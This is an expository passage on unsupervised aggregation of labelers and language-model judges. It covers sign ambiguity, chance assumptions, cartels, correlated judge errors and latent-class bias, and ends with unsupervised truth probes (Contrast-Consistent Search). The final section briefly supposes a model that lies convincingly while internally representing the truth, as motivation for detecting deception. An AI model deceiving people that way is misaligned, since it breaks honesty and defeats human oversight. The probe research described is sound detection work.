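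In *Crowdsourcing Regression*, Tenzer, Dror and colleagues (2022) developed a related spectral method that estimates each expert's mean squared error when experts predict numbers instead of classes. Physicists have begun to use the classification methods to search for unknown particles, where no one can label the training examples. In *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches*, Alves, Almeida and Pimentel (2026) used i-SML, SUMMA and other methods to combine anomaly detectors, and tested the combinations on simulated collisions. The combinations usually did somewhat worse than the best single detector for a given kind of signal, but they were more reliable across different kinds, which matters when nobody knows what the signal will look like.

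In a real search of this kind, physicists can be confident that signals are the rarer class, so the prevalence anchor is available. But it is hard to use because that rarity also makes the covariances between detectors small. If one collision in a thousand contains a signal, $1-b^2$ is about 0.004, and two detectors with balanced accuracies of 0.9 have a covariance of only 0.0026.

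## Assuming that labelers beat chance

When nobody can check an item and nobody knows which class is more common, most methods choose the orientation by assuming that the labelers do better than chance. Researchers state this assumption in at least five ways that are not equivalent, and two of them can lead to opposite orientations from the same votes.

"Better than guessing" has to refer to balanced accuracy. If 80% of the items are positive, a labeler with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.05 is right on 69% of them. But the labeler answers yes on 95% of negatives and 85% of positives, so its balanced accuracy is 0.45 and its rescaled accuracy from the previous section, $a_i=2\pi_i-1$, is negative.

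### Five versions of the assumption

In the table, $m$ is the number of labelers, and $\mu_{gkl}$ is the average probability that labelers in group $g$ give answer $l$ to an item of class $k$.

| Condition | Formula | What it can orient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every labeler beats chance | $a_i>0$ for all $i$ | Two classes, with any labeler as the anchor |
| More than half of them do | $\#\{i: a_i>0\}>m/2$ | Two classes |
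| The average labeler does | $\sum_i a_i>0$ | Two classes |
| One named labeler does | $a_1>0$ | Two classes |
| In each group, the correct answer is likelier than any particular wrong one | $\kappa=\min_{g,\,k,\,l\neq k}(\mu_{gkk}-\mu_{gkl})>0$ | Any number of classes |

Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, make the strict assumption that each worker has at least a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. They cite four earlier papers as evidence that crowd workers at worst answer at random. They object to the common alternative assumption that average accuracy exceeds one half by a fixed margin, because some questions are too hard for any of the hired workers.

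Jaffe and colleagues require only that more than half of the classifiers have a balanced accuracy above 0.5. In *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, Bonald and Combes (2016) assume that workers beat chance on average and that at least three are not pure guessers. Zhang and colleagues use the gap $\kappa$, so they assume nothing about any individual worker.

The assumption that one particular labeler beats chance comes from content moderation. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, 2011) describes an algorithm that finds spam using readers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The algorithm measures how similarly people rated each pair of posts and uses the leading eigenvector of the resulting matrix to divide the posts into two groups, one labeled spam and the other not. It then compares these labels with the ratings of one person known to be right more than half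 the time, and swaps the labels if they disagree with that person on most posts. If the groups are correct and the trusted person is right on 55% of the posts, the final labels are reversed about 13% of the time with 100 posts and less than 0.1% of the time with 1,000. A website can use the method with only one trusted moderator, although that moderator could never read every post.

If every labeler beats chance, then three weaker assumptions also hold: more than half of the labelers beat chance, the average is positive, and any labeler can serve as the named one who beats chance. None of these three implies another. For example, a positive average guarantees that at least one labeler beats chance, but it doesn't identify which one.

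With two classes, a positive $\kappa$ means that each group's average sensitivity and average specificity both exceed 0.5. The average $a_i$ is then positive in every group, so the average condition holds if all the labelers answer equally many items. The count condition can still fail, since each group could consist of one expert and two people slightly below chance. Even if every labeler beats chance, $\kappa$ can be negative, as in the earlier example of workers who answer yes on 90% of positives and 60% of negatives.

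### When the count and the average disagree

Suppose five labelers are each equally accurate on positives and negatives. In one panel, three do barely better than chance and two do far worse, perhaps because someone swapped their answer codes. In another, two are experts and three do slightly worse than chance. The last two rows use the weighted vote from the previous section, with weights proportional to $a_i$.

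| | Panel with two reversed labelers | Panel with two experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaled accuracies $a_i$ | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.6, 0.6, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |
| Balanced accuracies | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 |
| Labelers above chance | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sum of the $a_i$ | −0.7 | 0.9 |
| Orientation chosen by the count | Right | Wrong |
| Orientation chosen by the average | Wrong | Right |
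| Accuracy of the weighted vote, right orientation | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy of the weighted vote, wrong orientation | 22.2% | 17.6% |

The panel with two experts also fails Zhang and colleagues' condition however one divides it, because two experts cannot be in three groups.

The count gives a labeler with a balanced accuracy of 0.51 as much influence as one with 0.95. This is useful if the main danger is a minority with reversed codes, as there might be among Jaffe and colleagues' classifiers. It works badly for a crowd with a few experts and many people who are close to guessing, where the average works better. If crowd workers are at worst random, the average cannot go wrong as long as at least one of them beats chance.

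The count is also harder to estimate, because it depends on the sign of every $a_i$. With 300 items and equally common classes, the covariance between an expert and one of the three near-guessers is −0.06, with a standard error of about 0.06. Sampling error could easily give a near-guesser the same estimated sign as the experts, which would change the count but barely change the sum.

### Agreement with the vote total

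A natural way to choose an orientation is to add up the votes on each item and pick the class names that make "positive" items get more yeses. This turns out to be the average condition. In the notation of the previous section, labeler $i$'s average answer on an item of class $Y$ is $(s_i-t_i)+a_iY$, so its covariance with the truth is $(1-b^2)a_i$. Covariances add, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}\Big(\sum_i f_i,\;Y\Big)=(1-b^2)\sum_i a_i.$$

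The vote total is positively correlated with the true class exactly when the sum of the $a_i$ is positive. The labelers' errors don't need to be independent, because the derivation uses only each labeler's average answer in each class.

The analyst does not observe $Y$, but a correctly fitted model gives its expected value for each pattern of votes, apart from the overall sign. This expected value has the same covariance with the vote total as $Y$ does, because the total depends only on the votes. Exchanging the classes reverses the sign of the covariance. If the classes are equally common, the covariance is 0.9 for the panel with two experts and −0.7 for the panel with two reversed labelers, so the rule rejects the correct orientation for the second panel. In a spectral method, the equivalent rule is to choose the sign that makes the sum of the entries of $v$ positive.

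Bonald and Combes apply the average condition through pairwise covariances. They assume that the classes are equally common and that each worker is equally accurate on both, so the covariance of workers $i$ and $k$ is $C_{ik}=a_ia_k$. Then

$$a_k\sum_i a_i=a_k^2+\sum_{i\neq k}C_{ik},$$

and the right-hand side can be estimated without labels. If the sum of the $a_i$ is positive, the right-hand side has the same sign as $a_k$. For a reversed labeler in the first column of the table, it is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.35, so the algorithm would conclude that this labeler beats chance.

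A sum close to zero makes the sign hard to determine. Bonald and Combes prove that the number of items any method needs can grow with the inverse square of the sum, so halving the sum can quadruple the data required. Their difficult case has two strong workers, two equally strong but reversed workers, and a crowd that barely beats chance. The four strong workers cancel out in the sum, and only their weak correlations with the crowd show which pair is right.

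Comparing the inferred classes with the majority vote is slightly different from comparing them with the vote total, because the majority vote ignores the margin. Suppose one labeler is perfect and two others are right 27.5% of the time on each class. The $a_i$ are 1, −0.45 and −0.45, which sum to 0.1, so comparing with the vote total gives the right orientation. But the majority is right only when at least one of the weak labelers is, which happens on 47.4% of the items, so comparing with the majority vote gives the wrong one.

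The condition researchers state may also differ from the one their method uses. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) combine classifiers using weighted logical rules, such as "a classifier that is not making an error gives the true answer". They note that the rules fit equally well after flipping every error rate and every true answer, unless known relations between categories break the symmetry. For the remaining cases they assume that most classifiers beat chance, which sounds like the count condition. But they implement this assumption with a low-weight rule that each classifier's answer is correct. Violations of the rule add up over all classifiers and items, so it favors the orientation that agrees with more individual answers. This is the average condition when classes are equally common, and it would fail for the panel with two reversed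 labelers even though most of that panel beats chance.

### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, an average accuracy above $1/K$, the rate expected from guessing, is not enough to name the classes correctly. Suppose labelers sort equal numbers of cat, dog and wolf pictures. They call 90% of the cats "cat" and split the rest evenly between the other two names. They call 40% of the dogs "dog" and 60% "wolf", and they call 40% of the wolves "wolf" and 60% "dog". Their overall accuracy is 56.7%, but exchanging the names of the dog and wolf classes raises the apparent accuracy to 70%. Both figures are above one third, while the other four namings give 15% or 21.7%.

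Requiring more than one third therefore eliminates four of the six namings, and the more accurate of the remaining two is wrong. Labelers beat chance on every class here, since they name even the dogs and wolves correctly 40% of the time. The condition fails because one wrong answer is more common than the right one, which makes $\kappa$ equal to −0.2.

Assuming that labelers beat chance can rule out all but one naming when there are two classes, but it may leave several when there are more. Any labeler's apparent accuracy, averaged over all $K!$ namings, is exactly $1/K$, because every class receives every name equally often. Two classes have only two namings, so if accuracy is below $1/2$ under one, it must be above $1/2$ under the other. With three classes there are six namings, and accuracy can be above $1/3$ under several of them.

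Some theorems nevertheless rely on the threshold of $1/K$. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing (2014)* proves that, as the number of workers grows, the majority vote becomes correct on every item if the workers' average accuracy stays above $1/K$. The bound behind this result contains the quantity $\frac{K}{K-1}(\bar w-\frac1K)$, where $\bar w$ is the average accuracy. If workers spread their errors evenly over the wrong answers, this quantity is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of each wrong one. With three classes and an average accuracy of 40%, each wrong answer has a probability of 30%, so the gap is 0.1. When errors are even, the gap is positive exactly when accuracy is above $1/K$. This equivalence doesn't hold for dogs and wolves, because people confuse them mainly with each other.

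If $\kappa$ is positive, the largest-entry rule of Zhang and colleagues names every class correctly. A single specified labeler can also be used to name the classes if that labeler's most common answer for each class is correct. A few checked items can be used too, but they must include examples of at least $K-1$ classes.

### Why the unlabeled data cannot confirm it

Every $a_i$ changes sign in the mirror solution. If the sum is positive in one solution, it is negative in the other, and the same is true of the named labeler's $a_1$. With an odd number of labelers and none exactly at chance, more than half beat chance in exactly one of the two solutions. So whatever the votes are, one solution satisfies the condition, and a program that imposes it returns that solution, with estimated accuracies that match the analyst's assumption. For the panel with two experts, an analyst who assumes that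 more than half beat chance will find three labelers at 0.55 and two at 0.2, and may take this as confirmation.

If errors are independent, the data can refute the stronger claim that every labeler beats chance, because labelers on opposite sides of chance have negative covariances. In both panels above, the covariances would divide the labelers into groups of three and two. This would refute the claim but would not show which group is below chance. If all the covariances are positive, every labeler may still be below chance.

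A related test does not assume independence. Two judges who are each right on at least 90% of yes-or-no questions can disagree on at most 20% of them, since one of the two is wrong whenever they disagree. If they disagree on 30%, at least one is right less than 90% of the time. Corrada-Emmanuel uses this kind of arithmetic to build alarms for language-model judges, which never go off when all the judges meet the required standard. But if the standard is only to beat 50%, the limit on disagreement rises to 100%, and two judges will almost never trigger an alarm.

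Using agreement as a measure of quality may even make the assumption false. *Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) studies workers who want to appear well informed so that they keep getting work, and who share a prejudice unrelated to the correct answers. When translating a word, for instance, they might all expect the answer to be the word that sounds similar. If each worker expects the others to report the prejudice, reporting it is the best way to agree with them, even for those who know the language. The paper compares this with a situation in which everyone reports honestly and the true answers have the same distribution as the prejudice. The reports are identical in both situations, so a method that rates the honest workers as reliable will rate the prejudiced ones as reliable too. A small set of items with known answers removes the incentive, because workers who report the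 prejudice will contradict those answers.

### Evidence from outside the data

The most common support for the assumption is a labeler's past performance. Shah and colleagues note that several organizations test and calibrate crowd workers before employing them, and design one of their estimators for workers whose approximate order of ability is known. Past performance is less reliable evidence the more the new task differs from the old one. Ahn (2026) presents *AGORA*, a method for combining the ratings of language-model judges, and cites findings that a judge's agreement with people changes with the systems it rates, the range of ratings and the task. Ahn concludes that each new setting needs its own reference set of a few hundred human-rated items.

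Choosing the orientation alone requires far fewer checked items. For the panel with two reversed labelers, the weighted vote is right on either 77.8% or 22.2% of the items, depending on the orientation. Checking nine random items and choosing the orientation that gets most of them right would pick the correct one about 97% of the time. By contrast, showing that a weak labeler with 55% accuracy beats chance by two standard errors takes about 400 checked items.

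Reversed labelers become useful when more labels are available. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves a bound on the error of the best weighted vote in which each judge's contribution depends only on $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the judge's accuracy. A judge who is right 30% of the time contributes as much as one who is right 70% of the time, because the vote can reverse the weaker judge's answers. Li calibrated panels of 38 to 174 judges and reward models (models that score answers) on half of each of four benchmarks and tested them on the other half. On every benchmark, the full panel gave better probabilities than its five most accurate members. On the benchmark with the largest panel, the average log loss, which penalizes confident errors, was 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five. Much of the benefit probably comes from weak judges whose disagreement marks difficult items.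 Reversing a judge's answers safely still requires labels or some other way to tell that the judge is usually wrong.

The prevalence anchor from the previous section is often unavailable when judges compare two answers, because randomizing the order of the answers makes "A is better" and "B is better" equally common.

### Panels of language-model judges

Developers often have several language models judge which of two answers is better and accept the majority's verdict. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, try to predict which verdicts are wrong without using ground-truth labels. One method they test fits a Dawid–Skene model to the votes. It starts EM from the share of votes for each answer, then chooses the orientation that agrees with the majority votes. The starting point already favors that orientation, so the last step probably changes little.

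The method's risk score is the entropy of the inferred probability $\rho$ that answer A is better,

$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho).$$

The binary entropy of $\rho$ is 0.47 bits at both $\rho=0.9$ and $\rho=0.1$, and Ba and colleagues note that swapping the orientation does not change it. Label switching therefore does not affect the ranking of items from most to least uncertain. The AUC for distinguishing the majority's errors from its correct verdicts was between 0.55 and 0.73 on five benchmarks, and would have been the same with every class name reversed.

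The orientation matters when someone uses the model's verdicts, as Ba and colleagues do in a separate experiment. Reversing the names would turn an error rate of 20% into 80%, and the items with the lowest entropy would generally be the most likely to be wrong. The majority rule was a reasonable choice on these benchmarks. Measured against the correct answers, which Ba and colleagues used only for evaluation, the majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of the test items. A developer without correct answers can only assume that a new task resembles these benchmarks.

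Other methods build the orientation into the model. Ba and colleagues' own risk score, for example, assumes that every judge responds positively to a shared preference between the two answers. They describe this preference as the panel's consensus rather than the correct answer, and the votes can't support a stronger claim.

Ahn applies a similar constraint to numerical ratings. Each item has a hidden quality $\theta_i$, and judge $j$ gives it a rating of at least $k$ with probability

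$$P(Y_{ij}\ge k)=\sigma(\alpha_j\theta_i-\beta_{jk}),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, $\alpha_j$ measures how strongly the judge responds to quality, and the $\beta_{jk}$ describe how strict the judge is. Reversing the signs of all the $\alpha_j$ and all the $\theta_i$ leaves every probability unchanged. Ahn prevents this by requiring every $\alpha_j$ to be positive, so a higher $\theta_i$ always means higher expected ratings. This is the assumption that every labeler beats chance, although requiring one trusted judge's $\alpha_j$ to be positive would have fixed the direction of the scale.

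Under the stronger constraint, the model can't flip a reversed labeler's ratings and use them, so it can only reduce that labeler's weight toward zero. If a panel contains two opposed groups, the model can give substantial weight to only one of them. This will probably be the group whose members agree more strongly, since that explains more of the data. In the panel with two reversed labelers, it would be the reversed pair, whose balanced accuracy is 0.25.

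The scale does not seem to have been reversed in Ahn's tests, since a reversal would have made the combined scores correlate negatively with human ratings. With a panel of five models, the rank correlations were 0.56 for news summaries, 0.71 for dialogue and 0.43 for translations, each slightly higher than for a simple average of the models' ratings. But a method that assumes independent errors can still go wrong when every model on the panel beats chance. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that, if the votes depend on one another in certain ways, such a method continues to err on a constant share of items however many judges are added.

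## When labelers share errors or are mostly wrong

An unsupervised model can mislabel items in three ways. In a *reversal*, it chooses the wrong orientation, so it finds the right classes but swaps their names. Swapping the names back fixes this error but not the other two. In a *substitution*, the model finds a different variable that the labelers share. For example, if judges asked to pick the more accurate of two answers all prefer the longer one, the model's classes reflect length. In a *partial reversal*, the orientation is right for most items but wrong for a subset, such as questions that invite a common misconception.

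### Right on most questions, wrong on some

Suppose five labelers answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions, of which 100 invite a common misconception. Each labeler is right on 90% of the ordinary questions and 20% of the misconception questions. Within each group of questions, the labelers err independently, and the correct answer is yes half the time.

| | Ordinary questions | Misconception questions | All questions |
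| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One labeler | 90% | 20% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 99.1% | 5.8% | 89.8% |
| Majority vote, all answers reversed | 0.9% | 94.2% | 10.2% |
| Majority vote, only misconception questions reversed | 99.1% | 94.2% | 98.7% |

Every labeler has a balanced accuracy of 0.83, so all five versions of the chance assumption hold, and the majority gives the right orientation. Adding labelers would make the majority less accurate on the misconception questions. With 25 labelers, it would be right on nearly all the ordinary questions and almost none of the misconception questions. A small random check could miss the problem, since nine random questions include no misconception question 39% of the time.

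The shared errors also make the labelers look more accurate than they are. If errors were independent given the truth, two labelers' answers (coded +1 and −1) would have a covariance of $0.66^2$, or 0.44. The actual covariance is 0.61, because the labelers are often wrong together. A method that assumes independence attributes the extra agreement to accuracy and estimates that each labeler is right 89% of the time instead of 83%.

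The model recovers the answer these labelers find plausible, which matches the truth on 90% of the questions. A partial reversal is therefore a mild form of substitution, in which the model recovers some variable other than the truth. In a complete substitution, the recovered variable is unrelated to the truth, and neither orientation does better than chance.

### A group with its own target

Parisi and colleagues analyze substitution by adding a *cartel* to their panel of classifiers. Its members try to predict a target of their own instead of the truth. Let $a_i$ be an honest classifier's rescaled accuracy, as before, and let $\tau_j$ be a cartel member's rescaled accuracy measured against the target. Let $c$ be the target's own rescaled accuracy, which is 1 if the target is the truth, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is the opposite. If members' errors are independent given the target,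 and yes and no are equally common in both the truth and the target, the covariances are

$$q_{ij}=\begin{cases}a_ia_j & \text{two honest classifiers}\\ c\,a_i\tau_j & \text{one honest classifier and one cartel member}\\ \tau_i\tau_j & \text{two cartel members.}\end{cases}$$

When the classes are unequal in size, Parisi and colleagues multiply all three lines by $1-b^2$, where $b$ is the class imbalance of the true labels. Strictly, the last line should use the target's class imbalance instead.

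Parisi and colleagues prove that a cartel raises the rank of the off-diagonal covariance matrix from one to two. The strengths of the two groups are $\lambda_P=\sum a_i^2$ for the honest classifiers and $\lambda_C=\sum\tau_j^2$ for the cartel, and the two eigenvalues are those of the small matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda_P & c\sqrt{\lambda_P\lambda_C}\\ c\sqrt{\lambda_P\lambda_C} & \lambda_C\end{pmatrix}.$$

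If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, $c=0$, and one eigenvector has nonzero entries only for honest classifiers and the other only for cartel members. The weighted vote, SML, takes its weights from the leading eigenvector, so it gives no weight to the weaker group. If the honest group is weaker, SML reproduces the cartel's target and is right half the time, whichever sign is chosen. If $c=-1$, the cartel members are reversed labelers, so the rank falls back to one and only the sign is ambiguous.

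Parisi and colleagues repeated their simulations after replacing 33 of the 100 classifiers with a cartel. The cartel's target was unrelated to the truth, and each member had a balanced accuracy of 0.7 against that target. The 67 honest classifiers again had balanced accuracies between 0.3 and 0.8. Over 3,000 runs, SML was much more accurate than majority voting. Starting EM from SML's labels improved them only slightly. Starting it from the majority vote gave erratic results, and some runs settled at a local maximum with low accuracy.

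Majority vote does poorly because the cartel outvotes the honest classifiers. On an average question, the honest classifiers cast about 7 more votes for the right answer than for the wrong one, because many of them are close to guessing. The cartel casts about 13 more votes for its target than against it. The target is the wrong answer on half the questions, and on those the cartel usually wins. If every classifier were equally accurate on both classes and the target were balanced, the majority would be right on about 61% of the questions, and a vote with the exact spectral weights would be right on more than 99%.

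Parisi and colleagues also varied the cartel's size, running each size 500 times. With a 20% cartel, SML was still nearly perfect, but majority voting and EM started from majority voting were both far from perfect. EM started from SML did no better than SML alone. All the methods failed once the cartel was too large.

The share of the panel that a cartel needs to match the other labelers depends heavily on how consistently its members follow their target, because a group's strength is a sum of squares. With a balanced target and the accuracies in these simulations, the two groups are equally strong when the cartel makes up about 37% of the panel. If each member followed the target 90% of the time instead of 70%, 13% would be enough.

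A cartel can also lead to the wrong choice of sign. Its members are at chance and some honest classifiers are below it, so only about 40 of the 100 classifiers are better than chance. This violates the assumption that most classifiers beat chance, even though SML gives the cartel almost no weight. In a finite sample, the members' entries in the eigenvector are small but tend to have the same sign, because the cartel's target happens to correlate slightly with the truth. If that sign is negative, about 60 entries are negative, and a rule that counts signs reverses every label. Using the sum of the entries to choose the sign is safer here because the cartel's entries are small.

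### Language-model judges that make the same mistakes

Labelers can share errors without colluding. Language models, for example, learn from overlapping data. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much shared errors reduce the value of a panel. The nine judges were models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

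The average correlation $\bar\phi$ between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes for $k$ judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}=2.18.$$

Adding more judges with this correlation would never raise the effective number of independent judges above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates predicted about 94%.

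All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. No analysis of the votes could detect these partial reversals, because the votes look like those on an easy question. About half the wrong answers on the 51 pairs were "contradiction", although people chose that answer for only 16.5% of all the pairs.

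Some of these errors may only be departures from a majority preference, because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes. The result was similar on two other sets of language questions (2.35 and 2.48) and on a test of choosing the better of two responses (1.99). The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may differ for newer models.

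Fitting a Dawid–Skene model did not help much. It was right on 70.7% of the pairs in the main test, slightly fewer than the majority vote, and its largest gain on any dataset was 0.8 percentage points. This is expected, because the model treats shared errors as evidence of accuracy.

The rule of choosing the orientation that agrees with the vote total relies on the average labeler beating chance. Dependence between labelers does not invalidate the rule, but it weakens the reasons for believing this assumption. Suppose each of nine judges has an 80% chance of being better than guessing on a new task. If these chances are independent, the probability that most of the panel beats guessing is 98%. If all nine judges succeed or fail together, it is only 80%, and adding more judges does not raise it.

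### When near-unanimity means the opposite

In their report on dependent judges, Balasubramanian and colleagues show how a method can fail even when it is given every judge's exact accuracy. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets whose parts tend to align. In their theorem, the judges are almost independent on negative items but strongly aligned on positive ones. Nearly all of them give the same answer on a positive item, and that answer is usually but not always correct.

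The following numbers satisfy the theorem's conditions for a very large panel:

| True class | Share of items | Judges voting yes | Label if errors are assumed independent | Best possible label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 37.5% | 90% | Positive | Positive |
| Positive | 12.5% | 10% | Negative | Positive |
| Negative | 50% | 30% | Negative | Negative |

Each judge has 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity. A method that assumes independence mislabels 12.5% of items. The best rule makes almost no errors, because it treats strong agreement in either direction as a sign that the item is positive.

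However, someone has to know that strong agreement on "no" indicates a positive item. An analyst could find the three groups of items from unlabeled votes, but not which true class the middle row belongs to. Assuming that the judges are accurate would favor the wrong class, because counting the middle row as negative makes the judges appear to have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 74%, both better than the true values.

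Balasubramanian and colleagues also tested Ising models, fitted without labels, on real data with six language-model judges. The most flexible version lets the dependence between judges differ by class.

| Task | Most flexible Ising model | Weighted vote assuming independence | Simple majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does a passage answer a question? | 90% | 82% | 80% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 79% | 72% | 69% |
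| Is a news summary accurate? | 68% | 61% | 60% |

These gains suggest that Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme can overcome correlated errors. The effective number of votes depends only on the average correlation between judges, but the pattern of their agreement can also be informative. Kohli tested weighted votes and the Dawid–Skene model, neither of which can use that pattern.

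### Latent classes that are not the truth

Researchers in medicine and survey methods have compared latent class estimates with definitive answers, and the models usually seem to overstate accuracy. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, reports figures for 666 people who took three hearing tests and a definitive examination.

| Test | False positives, latent class model | False positives, definitive method | Missed cases, latent class model | Missed cases, definitive method |
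| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

In another of Spencer's examples, 954 University of Maryland graduates answered three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a D or an F. The latent class model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of the people with such a grade, but according to university records it missed 26.2%. Graduates who had forgotten a bad grade or wanted to hide it presumably failed to report it each time, so the model put them in the class without one. The other class was therefore closer to the graduates who admitted to a bad grade than to all those who had received one.

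Spencer extends a 1988 result by John Uebersax that explains this optimism. The result requires that a labeler do at least as well as chance when measured against the latent class, and that the true class give no further information about the labeler's answers once the latent class is known. Under these conditions, the labeler answers yes at the model's estimated false-positive rate on truly negative items in the negative latent class, and at least as often on truly negative items in the positive latent class. The true false-positive rate therefore cannot be lower than the estimated one, and the same argument applies to missed cases.

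The second condition often fails in medicine. As *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* notes, several tests may measure the same biomarker, or all of them may work better on severe cases. Suppose 40% of patients have a disease, half of them severely. Three tests each detect 95% of severe cases and 35% of mild ones, with a specificity of 95%. Their errors are independent within each of the three groups of patients. Fitting a model with only two classes gives these estimates:

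| | True value | Two-class estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prevalence | 40% | 25% |
| Sensitivity of each test | 65% | 89% |
| Specificity of each test | 95% | 91% |

The model counts most of the mild cases as healthy, so it greatly overstates sensitivity and slightly understates specificity. Three tests provide seven independent numbers and the model has seven unknowns, so it still fits the data perfectly, and no goodness-of-fit test could reveal the missing class. Even a fourth test with the same properties would help little. All four tests would be positive for 16.6% of patients, while the two-class estimates predict 16.1%, a difference too small to detect in a study of a few hundred patients.

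*Latent Class Analysis*, a simulation study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, also found severe bias with a few tests and a couple of hundred patients when the truth was more complex than the model. The bias was most worrying when the disease was rare. In these simulations, poor fit was often a warning sign in small samples. But different latent class models could agree on unreliable estimates, so agreement between them was not reassuring.

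The bias can also make labelers look worse than they are. Spencer gives an example where outside information completely determines a labeler's answers, and the model estimates a false-positive rate near 100%, though the true rate is about 50%. He also derives lower bounds on the true error rates and applies them to 271 American criminal trials. A latent class model estimated that juries convict 25% of defendants whom they should acquit, and that judges would convict 37%. If Spencer's assumptions hold, the true rate is at least about 25% for juries but could be as low as 19% for judges. The bounds apply whether the "correct" verdict depends on what the defendant did or on what the evidence proved.

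### Detecting and reducing shared errors

A second large eigenvalue can be a sign of a substitution if only some of the labelers share the other variable. Parisi and colleagues conjecture that $k$ independent cartels produce a matrix of rank $k+1$. But we can't tell from a higher rank alone what caused it or which eigenvector follows the truth. In the real datasets where most of their algorithms did little better than guessing, nobody had planted a cartel, yet the first two eigenvalues accounted for 51.4% and 15.0% of the total on average.

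If all the labelers share the other variable, the rank stays at one and there is no warning. A partial reversal raises the rank only if some labelers are more prone to it than others. In the misconception example, all labelers are equally prone, so every covariance is 0.61 and the matrix has rank one. A full reversal does not change the rank.

Modeling the dependence can separate the truth from another shared variable and correct some partial reversals, as in the Ising example, but only if the model describes the dependence correctly. The analyst needs to know which tests depend on one another, and *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concludes that the assumed form of dependence also matters. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest starting with an independence model and adding dependence if the judges' votes remain correlated after allowing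 for uncertainty about the true labels. Neither the correlation check nor the added dependence can detect a complete reversal.

Weighting labelers by estimated reliability helps against noise that they do not share. When Ahn added as many as eight judges that gave news summaries random ratings, the weighted scores' correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.54 and 0.56, while the simple average's correlation fell from 0.54 to 0.44. The method can easily discount random judges because they don't agree with any others, but judges that share an error look reliable because they agree with one another. Ahn leaves dependence between judges to future work.

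More diverse labelers can make substitutions and partial reversals rarer. They also make a reversal less likely, because a single cause is less likely to push most of the panel below chance. But choosing models from different developers may not provide enough diversity. In Kohli's main test, the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different developers, and keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also reduced it to 1.94. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people would provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of questions, so adding people to a panel may help more than adding another model.

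Checking some items against the truth can address all three failures. A few random items are usually enough to correct a reversal. A larger random sample can expose a complete substitution, because the labels will be right only about half the time. To find a partial reversal, someone has to suspect a particular subset and check items from it. In the misconception example, the majority would be wrong on at least eight of nine questions drawn from that subset.

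## The undetermined sign of an unsupervised truth probe

Checking items against the truth requires someone who can recognize the right answer, but people now ask language models questions that nobody can easily check. A model trained to imitate human writing learns common misconceptions along with facts, and one trained to produce answers that people rate highly may learn errors that the raters miss. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed reading a model's answers from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, instead of from what it writes. Their example is a program trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that rewards lying. It might learn to lie convincingly but still represent internally which of its statements are false.

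A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers usually train probes on statements labeled true or false, but the hardest questions have no such labels. Labels also record what people believe rather than what a model knows, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that there is no ground truth for a model's knowledge. Training a probe without labels avoids both problems, but it doesn't determine which of the probe's two outputs means "true" and which means "false".

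### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

Burns and colleagues' method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be right answers to the same question. It has six steps:

1. Write out each question twice, once answered yes and once answered no. The two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", form a *contrast pair*.
2. Run both texts through the language model and record the activations $\phi(x^+)$ for the yes version and $\phi(x^-)$ for the no version, usually at the last word.
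3. Subtract the average activations of all the yes versions from each yes version, and do the same for the no versions. The two members of a pair differ in their last word and in whether they are true. This mean-centering removes the average effect of the last word.
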